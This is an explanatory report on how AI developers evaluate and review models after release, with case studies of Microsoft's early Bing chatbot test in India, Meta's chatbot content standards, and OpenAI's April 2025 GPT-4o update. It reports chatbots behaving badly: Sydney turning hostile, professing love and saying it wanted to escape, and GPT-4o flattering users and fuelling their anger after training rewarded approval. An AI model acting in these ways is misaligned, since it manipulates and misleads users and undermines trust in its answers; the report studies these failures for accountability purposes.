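The paper counts 1,302 (87%) of the developers' own evaluations at release and 191 (13%) afterwards. The figure of 1,302 is 186 reports multiplied by seven topics, and in 873 of those cases the developer had reported nothing. Later sources count only for the topics they cover, so a fairer comparison is between the remaining 429 evaluations or mentions at release and the 191 afterwards, which puts about 31% after release. Even this may overstate how often developers reassess their models, because a single later paper can contribute results for several models.

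The table breaks down the effort by topic. The later figures for developers come from subtracting the 186 release reports from the paper's totals for each topic. They add up to 220, not the 191 given in the text, so they are only a rough guide.

| Topic | Release reports that mention it (of 186) | Developers' later entries | Outsiders' entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias and stereotypes | 61 | 33 | 465 |
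| Sensitive content, such as hate speech | 93 | 96 | 1,388 |
| Unequal performance across groups | 65 | 38 | 386 |
| Environmental cost | 77 | 28 | 154 |
| Privacy | 32 | 22 | 162 |
| Financial cost | 86 | 3 | 164 |
| Working conditions of data labellers and moderators | 15 | 0 | 0 |

Reuel and colleagues found that developers' later evaluations tended to be more thorough than those at release. For example, OpenAI released GPT-3.5 without a report and published results on its fairness a year and a half later. Information on the environmental impact of Google's Gemini 2.0 and of Mistral Large, from the French company Mistral, appeared roughly six to eighteen months after their release. The researchers call these observations preliminary because so few later evaluations exist. They also point out that a model may already be in wide use by the time such results appear, too late to help people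 choose between models.

OpenAI had published no baseline for GPT-3.5 at release, so the later fairness results cannot show whether the original decision was sound.

The dataset also leaves out the effects that matter most for such a judgement. Reuel and colleagues included only properties of the model itself, not consequences for people and society, such as changes in trust or inequality. OpenAI's studies of distressed users and Anthropic's studies of how people use Claude would not count. The 13% and 31% figures therefore cover only how often developers publish further tests of a model, and the share of releases that lead to a study of the people affected remains unknown.

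### What outsiders add

Outside evaluators produce far more evaluations than developers do, and in more detail. Their average score was 2.64 out of 3, against 0.77 for developers. The scoring exaggerates this gap, because a topic that a developer ignored counts as zero, while a topic that outsiders ignored is left out of their average. The published averages imply that developers scored about 1.7 at release on the topics they did mention and about 2 in their later evaluations, still clearly below the outside evaluators.

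But their coverage is uneven. About half of their entries concern sensitive content. They test popular American models most, followed by Chinese ones, and give models with fewer users much less scrutiny.

Outsiders can send a model thousands of prompts to look for bias, but they cannot find out what its data labellers earned unless the developer tells them, which explains the zero in the last row of the table. They can assess energy use only in part. One person the researchers interviewed said that emissions depend on where a data centre is, and that some providers will not reveal even its postcode.

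Developers could fill these gaps, but on some topics they have been disclosing less. Reporting on environmental impact at release fell sharply after the third quarter of 2023. Meta described its bias tests well for its early Llama models but only vaguely for its most recent release in the dataset.

### What companies publish about use and effects

For effects on society, the broadest review comes from the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that works with companies, universities and civil-society groups. Pratt and Tanjaya, in *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models*, its 2025 progress report, looked at whether organisations follow four practices:

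- Sharing information on use. They found little evidence of this from companies that keep their models on their own servers, apart from an early example by Anthropic. For models that anyone can download they also found little. Most of the available information came from outsiders, through surveys, journalism and collections of conversations.
- Supporting research on effects such as changes in employment or emissions. Universities, civil-society groups and watchdogs led this work.
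- Reporting incidents and violations of a company's rules. Companies that host their own models do monitor for abuse, but they seldom publish summaries of what they find.
- Sharing feedback from users. Nearly every company has a form or an email address for complaints. Few disclose what people said or what the company did about it.

Companies receive this information but mostly don't share it. Partnership on AI's companion post, *Tech Industry Leaders Can Shape Responsible AI Beyond Model Deployment*, describes Anthropic's work on the economic effects of Claude and Meta's research into the carbon footprint of AI as "the exception and not the rule".

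Both examples are narrower than a full impact assessment. Usage data can show which tasks people use a chatbot for, but not whether they end up better off. A carbon footprint is an effect on society, but it doesn't show how the model affects users. The report is a review of public documents, informed by discussions with more than 30 people and organisations, and the Partnership itself chose the two exceptions as good examples.

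The annual Foundation Model Transparency Index grades large developers out of 100 on what they disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, 2025) reports that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Use and impact after release were among the areas where companies disclosed least, along with training data and the computing power used in training. Companies were more willing to publish tests of their models' capabilities and risks.

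The fall in the average score is harder to interpret than the ranking of topics, because adding companies or stricter questions to an index can lower the average. The low scores on impact are consistent with what Pratt and Tanjaya found by a different method. Wan suggests that major companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but have little reason to aim for a high one.

### What companies may know and not publish

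All of these counts rest on published documents, and companies almost certainly do more than they publish. The abuse monitoring that Pratt and Tanjaya describe is one sign. Another comes from the ten interviews Reuel and colleagues held with people who build or evaluate models, in which one interviewee from a company said that sensitive content gets "very intensive evaluation", especially at firms like OpenAI and Anthropic. Yet the release reports of those two companies averaged only about 1.3 out of 3 on that topic. The remark is weak evidence, since it comes from one person who may not work at either firm, but if it is right, the reports leave out a good deal of work.

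Developers have ordinary reasons to hold results back. A published finding of harm can lead to lawsuits, regulatory action or bad press, and details of how people use a model may help a competitor. One interviewee said of environmental costs that companies "don't want to make themselves look bad, so they just don't report anything". Another said their organisation plays down its work on bias because of the political climate. Slow internal approval, an issue raised at the US government's workshops, also delays publication.

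Other interviews suggest that some of the missing studies were never done. The person who described intensive testing of sensitive content also said that evaluations often go ahead only if they help sell the product, affect business figures or are required by law. Others mentioned a lack of staff and of reliable methods, particularly for privacy and labour conditions. Developers of open-weight models may also lack the usage records that such studies need.

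Outsiders cannot tell whether a company ran a study and didn't publish it or never ran one, and the two problems have different remedies. Reuel and colleagues recommend legal protection for companies that disclose problems in good faith, which could lead companies to release results they already have. If no study exists, the company would need staff and a reason to run one, or it would have to give outsiders the data to do so.

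## Two failures of sign-off: Microsoft's Bing chatbot and Meta's chatbot rules

Outsiders seldom see who approved an AI release or what those people knew, but in two cases court testimony and an internal document exposed some of the process. In 2022 Microsoft tested a chatbot for its Bing search engine on people in India before a required safety review, and user complaints did not reach an executive responsible for the product. At Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, legal, policy and engineering staff all approved rules that let chatbots hold romantic conversations with children.

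### The Deployment Safety Board

Microsoft has worked with OpenAI since 2019 and builds OpenAI's models into its own products. A joint Deployment Safety Board reviews the most capable of these models for both companies. Microsoft described the board in *Microsoft's AI Safety Policies* (2023), which it prepared for a summit on AI safety held by the British government. The two companies set up the board's procedures in 2021, and a review runs roughly like this:

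1. Microsoft and OpenAI agree on capability thresholds. A model that reaches one needs a review before its first release, or before either company puts it into a further product.
2. Staff write up the risks they have identified, how they measured them and what they did about them. They may include results from adversarial tests and from outside evaluators.
3. The board reviews this material. Part of its task is to find out what the model can do.
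4. Microsoft then reviews the finished product separately, with its filters and other safeguards in place.

The board therefore mainly judges the model, leaving Microsoft to judge the product alone. Microsoft says the board reviewed GPT-4, the OpenAI model behind the Bing chatbot, but its description doesn't say when. The date matters because a version of GPT-4 reached the public in India well before the official launch.

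### The test in India

The best evidence that Microsoft skipped the review is testimony from Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* (2026), an article from the news site TechCrunch, reports her testimony that Microsoft deployed a version of GPT-4 in India through Bing before the board had evaluated it. She did not think this model posed a huge risk, but she thought the company needed procedures it could rely on people to follow as the technology grew more powerful.

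The New Yorker had reported the incident a month earlier, in April 2026, in an investigation of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the passage in *OpenAI #16*. Tasha McCauley, then an OpenAI director, was leaving a meeting when an employee asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Altman had briefed the directors for many hours without mentioning it. Jacob Hilton, then an OpenAI researcher, told the magazine that the incident was "kind of completely ignored". TechCrunch lists the India test among the warning signs that led the directors to briefly dismiss Altman in 2023.

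Microsoft spokesman Frank Shaw told the New York Times, which reported on the test in 2024, that GPT-4 was not involved. Microsoft later confirmed that it was, according to *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, the Indian outlet Madhyamam's summary of the New Yorker investigation. Madhyamam places the confirmation after the New Yorker article but quotes no statement from the company, so the date is uncertain.

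According to the same summary, OpenAI had advised Microsoft against the test, but OpenAI's leadership did not know about it at the time. Both could be true if the advice came from less senior staff, or if Microsoft went ahead later without telling anyone. In either case, the people with authority to object would have lacked the information they needed.

| Claim | Who has made it |
|---|---|
| Microsoft tested a chatbot in India before the 2023 launch | Microsoft |
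| The test used a version of GPT-4 | Campbell, in court; Microsoft too, after first denying it, according to Madhyamam |
| The board had not yet evaluated that version | Campbell, in court; the New Yorker |
| OpenAI had advised against the test | The New Yorker, as Madhyamam summarises it |
| Altman did not mention the test when he briefed OpenAI's directors | The New Yorker |

Nobody in these accounts explains why Microsoft went ahead. Its staff may have decided to ignore the board, or may have thought a limited trial did not count as a release. The trial should have counted under the board's rule, because members of the public were using the model.

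### Complaints on a support forum

On 23 November 2022, someone posted on Microsoft Answers, the company's support forum, that a chatbot called "Sidney" was misbehaving. Microsoft's code name for the chatbot was Sydney. Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* describes an exchange in which the bot grew rude, while the user swore at it and threatened to expose its behaviour. Semafor (2023) found that the chatbot had called a user "irrelevant and doomed". Another user asked Microsoft to remove the bot or fix it completely. The customer-service representative who replied did not seem to know the product and asked whether the post was about Bing.

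Three months later, after similar replies had made headlines in the United States, Mikhail Parakhin, Microsoft's head of advertising and web services, defended the earlier testing. He wrote on Twitter that Sydney had been running in several markets for a year with "literally zero negative feedback of this type". He later conceded that the team's analysis seemed to have missed some instances.

A few forum posts can show that a fault exists and roughly how to reproduce it, but not how common it is, especially when nobody outside Microsoft knows how many people used the test version. A tester who had read the November post could have argued with the chatbot for an afternoon to see what happened. According to Semafor's commentary on the case, the executives could be forgiven for not reading a few forum posts, but they should have known that chatbots tend to misbehave when users provoke them.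 Microsoft had learned this publicly in 2016, when it withdrew a chatbot from Twitter within 24 hours because it had begun posting racist and sexist messages.

The test's design may have made complaints harder to find. If, as Madhyamam reports, people in India did not know they were using GPT-4, they had no particular reason to contact the team testing it. They went to the general support forum, where staff were apparently unprepared for questions about an experimental chatbot.

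It is unclear which model produced the hostile replies. In February 2023 Microsoft told Semafor that it had begun testing a chat feature in India in late 2020, using "earlier models". According to Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023), its staff began exploring GPT-4 in the late summer of 2022, so by November the chatbot could have been running on GPT-4 or an older model. If GPT-4 produced the replies, users had found a fault in a model that the board had not yet evaluated. Even if an older model did, the complaints were a warning about putting a chatbot of this kind into a search engine, though not direct evidence about GPT-4.

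### The launch in February 2023

Microsoft did a good deal of testing before it launched the new Bing as a limited preview in February 2023. It worked with OpenAI to red-team a version of GPT-4 that had no added safeguards. A team from several disciplines then attacked the Bing application itself, and other testers looked for problems in ordinary use. Microsoft admitted people to the preview from a waiting list so that it could fix problems before a wider release.

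In March 2023, Microsoft announced that the Bing preview had been running on an early version of GPT-4 from the start, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Bing Has Been Using OpenAI's New GPT-4 For Five-Weeks* (2023). Users had therefore been talking to GPT-4 for five weeks before OpenAI announced it.

Within days of the launch, some users got hostile or bizarre replies. The best-known exchange, which Fortune (2023) summarised, was with Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist. The chatbot called itself Sydney, told Roose that it loved him, and claimed that he was not happily married. It also wrote that it wanted to escape the search engine.

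Long conversations were a large part of the problem. According to Microsoft's description of the system, for every reply the software gave the model the user's latest message, the recent conversation, a set of standing instructions, and the top search results. As a conversation grew, more of this input could come from earlier exchanges, including any strange or angry replies the model had already written. A model that continues text in keeping with what came before may then keep the same tone. Microsoft called the result "conversational drift".

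Microsoft responded by limiting how many exchanges a user could have with the chatbot before starting a new session. Windows Central reported that the first limit was five exchanges and that Microsoft was already raising it. The limit clears the conversation before it drifts far, but it does not change the model, and it also ends long conversations that are going well. Microsoft described the limit as one measure and said it was still evaluating others.

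On 22 February the Associated Press reported in *Despite strange A.I. behavior and major fixes* (2023) that Microsoft was bringing the chatbot to smartphones. The major fixes were less than a week old, so Microsoft had had little time to find out whether they worked, although it could watch how preview users reacted and was changing the product daily.

Microsoft's defence is that some faults come to light only in public use. Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice president, told Axios that "You can't build the perfect product in a lab," a remark quoted in *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. The point has some force, because the preview exposed the problem while the number of users was still limited, and Microsoft acted quickly. But the company had already released a chatbot to the public in India,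 where users had described the same behaviour. Although Microsoft says its tests there helped inform its later work, *The new Bing* describes the trouble with very long chats as something the company learned during the preview. When OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages in 2019, it studied each version before deciding on the next.

The Tribune's *OpenAI warned Microsoft to go slow on integrating its AI into Bing* cites a June 2023 Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI also urged caution, warning that it might take time to reduce inaccurate and strange responses. Microsoft went ahead with the launch. If the report is accurate, Microsoft overrode a warning as well as skipping the review in India. OpenAI had its own chatbot on the market by then, so it may have had commercial as well as safety motives, but its warning was specific and turned out to be right.

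### Whether the review would have caught it

The evidence doesn't show that the chatbot misbehaved because Microsoft skipped the board. The board looked mainly at what a model could do, while the hostile replies appeared in a particular product after many exchanges. Microsoft's own product reviewers were better placed to find these replies, but they either missed them or did not treat them as a reason to limit conversations before the launch.

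The company's automated tests suggest how that could happen. According to *The new Bing*, experts first wrote templates for conversations that might lead to harmful content. Software acting as a user then held conversations with Bing, and GPT-4 labelled the results using guidelines adapted from those that human experts use. Microsoft refined the guidelines until GPT-4's labels largely agreed with human ones, then calculated how well Bing avoided harmful content.

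This automated testing can cover far more conversations than human testers could, but it depends on someone having thought of the harm in advance. The new measures Microsoft names cover jailbreaks (attempts to get round a model's restrictions), harmful content, and claims that the chatbot's sources don't support. A declaration of love to a married journalist doesn't clearly fit any of these. Using GPT-4 to judge a product built on GPT-4 adds another risk, since both may miss the same problems, though comparing its judgments with human labels gives some protection. The document dates from April 2023, so some of these tests may have been added after the launch.

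A review of the India test might still have helped indirectly. After approving a trial, board members would have had reason to ask for its results before approving anything larger, and someone would then have had to look for complaints. Without that review, Parakhin could believe there had been no complaints.

### Meta's content standards

Meta's failure involved a written rule. In August 2025 Reuters reported on an internal Meta document, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", in an article carried by Global News as *Meta AI rules let bots hold 'sensual' chats with kids, report shows*. The document set out what Meta's staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training the company's chatbots. It ran to more than 200 pages and applied to the Meta AI assistant and to chatbots on Facebook, WhatsApp and Instagram. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering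 staff had approved it, including the company's chief ethicist.

The standards allowed a chatbot to hold "romantic or sensual" conversations with a child and to compliment a child's attractiveness, but not to describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. An exception to the standards' ban on hate speech let Meta AI write a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people. Meta AI could also make a false medical claim about a living public figure if it added a disclaimer that the claim was untrue.

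Other rules were strict, barring Meta AI from encouraging people to break the law and from giving definitive legal, medical or financial advice. The rules on images were very detailed. For instance, they allowed a picture of a man threatening a woman with a chainsaw but not one of him using it on her. The document was meant to set the outer limit of what Meta would tolerate, and it cautioned that its examples of acceptable output were not necessarily "ideal or even preferable".

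That purpose may help explain the rules, though it does not excuse them. Social media companies have long had to decide which user posts to leave up, and reviewers used to that work may ask only whether a sentence is bad enough to remove. Evelyn Douek, who studies platform regulation at Stanford Law School, told Reuters that a company allowing a user to post troubling material raises a different question from a company producing the material itself. The Reuters report does not show that the people who signed the standards had all carried over the habits of content moderation, but if they had, they would have been prone to miss the same problems, and more signatures would not have corrected this.

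### What Meta said and changed

Meta confirmed the document was authentic. After Reuters sent questions in early August 2025, the company removed the passages that allowed flirting and romantic role-play with children. Its spokesman Andy Stone called them "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and said Meta should never have allowed such conversations. According to Stone, Meta's policies already prohibited content that sexualises children, but enforcement had been inconsistent.

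Stone said Meta had not revised other passages that Reuters had raised with the company. Meta did not comment on the examples about race and false medical claims, and it declined to provide the updated standards. Outsiders therefore could not confirm the new wording or whether the chatbots' behaviour had changed.

The Wall Street Journal had reported before Reuters did that Meta's chatbots flirted or engaged in sexual role-play with teenagers, so Meta had public evidence about its product before anyone asked about the rules. Reuters does not say whether that coverage prompted Meta to re-examine the standards, but the passages on children stayed in them afterwards.

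Edward Markey, a US senator who had asked Meta in 2023 to keep minors away from its chatbots, wrote to the company again in September 2025. Markey (2025) asked how staff had produced and approved the standards, how the examples got into the document, and who approved them. He also asked whether Meta had studied the social and emotional effects of chatbots on young people. He had asked this in 2023 too, and wrote that Meta had ignored the question. He concluded that Meta either was hiding the results or had not done the research.

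Markey also asked whether red-teamers used the standards or had access to them. If they graded the chatbot's answers by whether the standards allowed them, a tester posing as a child could have received a romantic reply and recorded a pass. Human raters and automated tests that relied on the same standards would also have passed it. All three checks would then have approved behaviour that Meta later called an error, and careful work at each stage would only have made the results more consistent. It is not known whether Meta's tests worked this way.

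### How the signatories may have reasoned

Three departments and a chief ethicist approved the same document, and each may have reviewed it less carefully because the others were reviewing it too. The document's length makes this more plausible, since at two minutes a page, one careful reading of its 200 pages takes almost seven hours. A lawyer might reasonably have left the passages on children to policy staff, and policy staff might have assumed that a lawyer had checked them. But the Reuters account does not cover who read which pages, whether the reviewers saw one another's decisions, or whether anyone objected, and at least three other explanations fit the same facts.

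The signatories may have approved general principles while others wrote the examples, which is consistent with Stone's description of the faulty material as "examples and notes". Someone may also have added the examples after the approvals, in which case the reviewers never saw them. Or the reviewers may have read the passages closely and accepted them. The separate limit for children under 13 gives this last possibility some support, because whoever wrote it had evidently thought about where to draw a line, but it does not show that the signatories had.

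Each explanation would call for a different remedy. If the reviewers relied on one another, each would need to be responsible for particular pages. If examples were added to the document after approval, Meta would need version control. If the reviewers deliberately accepted the passages, more careful reading would not help, and Meta would need a reviewer with different priorities, such as a child-safety specialist with the power to block the text.

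### Automating the reviews

In May 2025, three months before the standards became public, the US broadcaster NPR reported that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its reviews of the privacy and social risks of new features. Product teams would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an immediate decision from an AI system. Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions and that human experts would still handle new and complex issues. NPR had seen internal documents in which Meta considered automating reviews in sensitive areas too, including AI safety and risks to young people.

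The plan concerned reviews of product changes, and nothing in NPR's report connects it with the approval of the chatbot standards. It could make a failure of that kind either less or more likely. Software doesn't get tired, so it could check every example in a long document against the company's policy on children. That would be useful if, as Stone said, the passages contradicted existing policy. But if the software used the standards to define acceptable behaviour, it would approve the same passages every time, and much faster than people could. A great deal would also depend on who decides which reviews are low-risk, because a review wrongly classed as low-risk would have no human reviewer.

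### Two different repairs

Microsoft had a review process, but the model reportedly reached users before the review took place. The most direct remedy is a technical lock that stops engineers from sending a model to users until the board has recorded its approval. A support agent who receives a post about an unknown chatbot should also be able to pass it to the team running the test, and whoever approves the next release should have to read the complaints that team received.

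Neither measure would have helped much at Meta, where all the required approvals had taken place. A lock would have opened as soon as the last department signed. Complaints could have revealed what the chatbots were doing, but a reviewer who checked them against the standards might have found nothing wrong. It might have helped to have people such as parents or child psychologists judge actual conversations without knowing what the rules allowed.

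Reuters came close to providing that judgement when it asked Meta about the passages. The company removed them within weeks, which suggests that someone there could recognise the problem once an outsider pointed it out. Why it took an outsider is less clear, because Meta's reply to Reuters did not explain how the passages got through.

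## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that flattered users so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. The update had done well in a trial on real users, although some of OpenAI's own testers felt something was off. OpenAI later described in detail how it had reviewed the update, and reporters interviewed employees about it, so outsiders can follow this failure more closely than the failures at Microsoft and Meta.

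### How training loosened the restraint on flattery

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what pleases them instead of what is true or useful. OpenAI found that the April version did this by flattering users, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger, urging impulsive actions and reinforcing negative emotions.

To make such an update, OpenAI first trains a base model on good answers written by people or other models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model answers prompts, OpenAI rates the answers, and training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. Each rating combines several reward signals with different weights, such as whether the answer is correct, whether it is safe, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave.

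For the April update, OpenAI added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory of past conversations and fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI did not publish the weights of the reward signals or explain what the primary one measures.

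A model can start to flatter users even if no single change to its training looks bad. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the primary signal scores an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while users' approval scores them 0.4 and 0.9. If approval has 20% of the weight, the honest answer scores higher, 0.72 to 0.58. If approval has 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.66 to 0.64. Two changes that each shift 20% of the weight to approval would both pass when tested separately, but the model would start to flatter users when they were combined. OpenAI does test many small adjustments separately before merging them, and it wrote that each of the April changes had looked beneficial individually.

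It is less clear how new the use of thumbs ratings was. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter explanation from the week of the rollback, described such ratings as an ordinary part of how the company teaches its models. Willison was surprised to gather from the longer account that OpenAI had apparently never used them as a reward in this way, despite collecting them for a couple of years. Both descriptions could be accurate if earlier models learned from the ratings in some other way.

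### What each stage measured

OpenAI's list of its usual stages puts expert trials before the A/B test, but employees' accounts suggest a different order. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) is a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. It describes engineers making many candidate versions and keeping the handful that scored best for intelligence and safety. OpenAI then tried those on users in an A/B test, and a version known internally as HH stood out. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone also judged HH, and the article describes the team's verdict after the A/B result.

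| Stage | What it measured | Result for HH | Could it block the release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality, usefulness | Generally good | Not formally, though weak candidates dropped out |
| Safety tests | Mostly direct harm by malicious users; also answers on subjects such as suicide and health | No failure reported | Yes, for direct harm |
| A/B test | Thumbs ratings, preferences between paired answers, patterns of use | Users liked it | No fixed rule, but its result carried the decision |
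| Expert trials | Whether the model's manner felt right | Slightly "off" | No |

OpenAI has not said whether anyone red-teamed this update.

None of the offline evaluations used to decide on the launch tested for sycophancy. A flattering model can still solve equations, and it may do well on a personality test that rewards warmth. The safety tests that could block the launch mainly covered users with bad intentions, rather than ordinary users who ask for an opinion on something like a business plan and receive false encouragement.

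OpenAI already knew that sycophancy was a risk. It had instructed models not to be sycophantic in its Model Spec, and staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o "for a while". Its researchers were also studying emotional reliance and mirroring, but OpenAI had not made their work part of the release process. Outside the company, a researcher had described the danger of "sycophant models" in 2021, and Anthropic had built a test for sycophancy in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) it was concerning that the company had released a model whose goals so clearly differed from the ones OpenAI wanted.

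Some of this concern predated ChatGPT. In 2020 OpenAI employees argued over Replika, an app that used the company's technology to provide artificial friends. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research, found that the model sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance when she asked about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts. She told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some of the harm from training chatbots to keep people coming back "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

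### An A/B test that favoured the fault

The A/B test did cover the behaviour, but it rewarded flattery instead of penalising it. OpenAI had just trained the model to earn thumbs-up ratings, and the test then counted those same ratings. If training had taught the model to flatter, flattery would improve its result. Both training and testing treated a user's approval as evidence of a good answer, so neither would catch a bad answer that users liked.

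A larger trial would only have measured users' approval more precisely. OpenAI needed a separate measure of the answers themselves, such as a sample that reviewers graded for sycophancy.

Using the A/B test to choose among several candidates made the problem worse, because training had already pushed every candidate towards approval and the test selected for approval again. If five versions were equally helpful and differed only in how much they flattered, and users enjoyed flattery, the most flattering version would tend to win. OpenAI's candidates differed in other ways too, so some of HH's lead may have come from real improvements, but the trial could not separate these from the effect of flattery.

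The version did well in the trial but drew complaints as soon as everyone had it, which still needs explaining. The reason may partly be who complained, since Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe the critics as OpenAI's most vocal users, and an average can rise while a minority becomes very unhappy. People may also enjoy one flattering answer but stop trusting the chatbot after twenty. After a full release, they can also compare screenshots and see that ChatGPT flatters other users too. OpenAI has not published figures showing how much each of these factors mattered.

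OpenAI's first explanation was closest to the second possibility. The company wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

### The testers' objection

OpenAI reported that some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, and that some were more concerned about the change in its tone and style. According to OpenAI, none of the hands-on testers explicitly flagged sycophancy.

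The employees described a more specific warning. A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for the chatbot's tone, told the Times that the team had found HH off because it was too eager to keep conversations going and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. The article places this before the decision to release.

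The two versions are consistent if the testers discussed sycophancy among themselves but used vaguer words in the formal review, so that the decision-makers received a less specific warning. If the decision-makers knew about the Slack discussion, OpenAI's published account understates what the company had been told. The available evidence doesn't settle which happened, but since three employees agree about the channel, it is hard to believe that nobody had identified the fault.

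OpenAI says it considered whether to hold back an update with good evaluations and A/B results "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers", and chose to launch. It therefore overruled its testers' flags, and the earlier calculations showed how much protection a company can lose by doing so.

The choice looks worse in hindsight than it may have at the time. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in under a year, and if testers had objected to all of them, their unease would have been weak evidence of a problem. The company has not said how often testers had objected before, or how often they had been right.

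Even so, counting the stages for and against was a poor way to weigh this warning. The offline evaluations had no sycophancy test, the safety tests covered other dangers, and the A/B test favoured agreeable answers. Only the expert testers could have recognised the fault, so if the model was sycophantic, OpenAI should have expected only them to object. Willison thought the biggest mistake was trusting automated evaluations and A/B tests over the testers, and OpenAI later conceded much the same.

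### Whether users came back

According to OpenAI, the decisive evidence was that people who tried the update liked it. It lists "usage patterns" among the things an A/B test measures, but gives them no special importance.

Four OpenAI employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred HH's responses and were more likely to return to it daily. The article reports that by April 2025, the rate at which people returned each day or week had become an important measure. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that OpenAI had hired an audience measurement company in early 2023 to track use, and that this was controversial among colleagues who judged their work by the quality of the research.

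OpenAI did not deny that it watches this number. Its spokesperson, Hannah Wong, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that people who return have found ChatGPT "useful enough to come back to". This argument is reasonable for many products, since someone who returns to a translation tool every day probably finds the translations good. But people also return to someone who praises them, and the two can't be distinguished by return rate alone. OpenAI's joint study with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which began in 2024, found that the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This doesn't prove that heavy use caused those outcomes, but it was a reason not to treat more use as good news.

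The two accounts are compatible, since "usage patterns" can include whether people return each day, but they suggest different fixes. If OpenAI misread what its users liked, better measures of satisfaction might be enough. If it also favored versions that brought people back, it had a commercial reason to prefer the faulty model, and asking users better questions would not remove that reason. The employees' account is supported in more detail by several people with knowledge of the company, but most spoke anonymously, and nobody has published how much the return rate rose or how heavily OpenAI weighed it.

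### From release to rollback

The episode lasted less than a week:

- Thursday 24 April. OpenAI began the rollout.
- Friday 25 April. It finished the rollout. In OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company described "subtle changes" that made the model more proactive and better at guiding conversations. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the update had improved both intelligence and personality.
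- Saturday 26 April. The Decoder (2025) reported Altman's admission that GPT-4o still "glazes too much", slang for excessive praise, and his promise of a fix.
- Sunday 27 April. After two days of watching early use and feedback, OpenAI concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation.
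- Monday 28 April. Teams met in an improvised war room in San Francisco, and OpenAI began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to avoid causing new faults.
- Tuesday 29 April. OpenAI announced in its release notes that it had reverted the update.

Developers can change a system prompt quickly because they do not have to retrain the model. However, OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) acknowledges that system prompts affect a model's answers less than further training does. Sunday's system prompt change reduced the damage while engineers prepared the rollback, but it could not remove what the model had learned from its rewards.

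### The version that came back

OpenAI told users that they now had an earlier version of GPT-4o with "more balanced" behaviour. This version, which staff called GG, dated from late March. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported in November 2025 that it was sycophantic too.

Their evidence includes Altman's public remark that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic and annoying. GG, the version OpenAI restored, was one of those updates. OpenAI could have gone back further, but GG was better than its predecessors at mathematics, science and coding, and the company did not want to lose those gains. OpenAI described GG as "more balanced", which was probably true in comparison with HH, but did not say in either of its two explanations that GG had the same kind of fault.

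There had been other signs in March, when Altman and other leaders received a series of strange emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe to them. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, said the messages had alerted the company to the new behaviour. OpenAI still had no test for this behaviour when it released HH the following month.

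GG's history also shows a weakness of A/B tests, which compare a new version with the one already in use. If the current model flatters people too much, a new one that flatters slightly more will look like a small change, and one that flatters equally will look like no change. A product can therefore change a lot over a series of such tests, because none of them compares the latest version with the first. A fixed standard, such as a maximum score on a sycophancy test, would not drift in this way.

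### The promised tests

OpenAI's most concrete promise was to add sycophancy evaluations to its release process, and it published results in the GPT-5 system card in August 2025. It scored each model's answers to a fixed set of messages that resembled real traffic and could draw out a bad response, with lower scores being better. The latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's fast model 0.052 and its slower reasoning model 0.040. In early A/B tests on real traffic, sycophancy was 69% less prevalent in a random sample of the fast model's responses than in GPT-4o's for free users, and 75% less prevalent for paying users.

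These results are encouraging, and measuring sycophancy on real traffic is the kind of check that was missing in April. But OpenAI gave only the relative fall, so readers cannot tell whether sycophancy dropped from 40% of responses to about 12% or from 4% to about 1%. The comparison also used the latest version of GPT-4o, not HH. Without a score for HH, nobody outside the company can check whether the new test would have caught the update that prompted it.

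When training GPT-5, OpenAI's staff scored its answers for sycophancy and used that score as a reward. If the later evaluation used the same scoring method, OpenAI was again testing a model on what it had trained the model to do. The risk is smaller than with thumbs ratings, because the new score is meant to measure sycophancy itself. But a model could learn to avoid the forms of flattery that the scoring detects and keep the subtler ones. Human graders who had no part in the training could check for this.

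Later system cards for ChatGPT's default models include less about sycophancy. The safety results in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), from May, include no sycophancy score, and the table of contents of OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for the August update, lists no section on it. OpenAI may still run the test internally, but outsiders can no longer track the result from one default model to the next.

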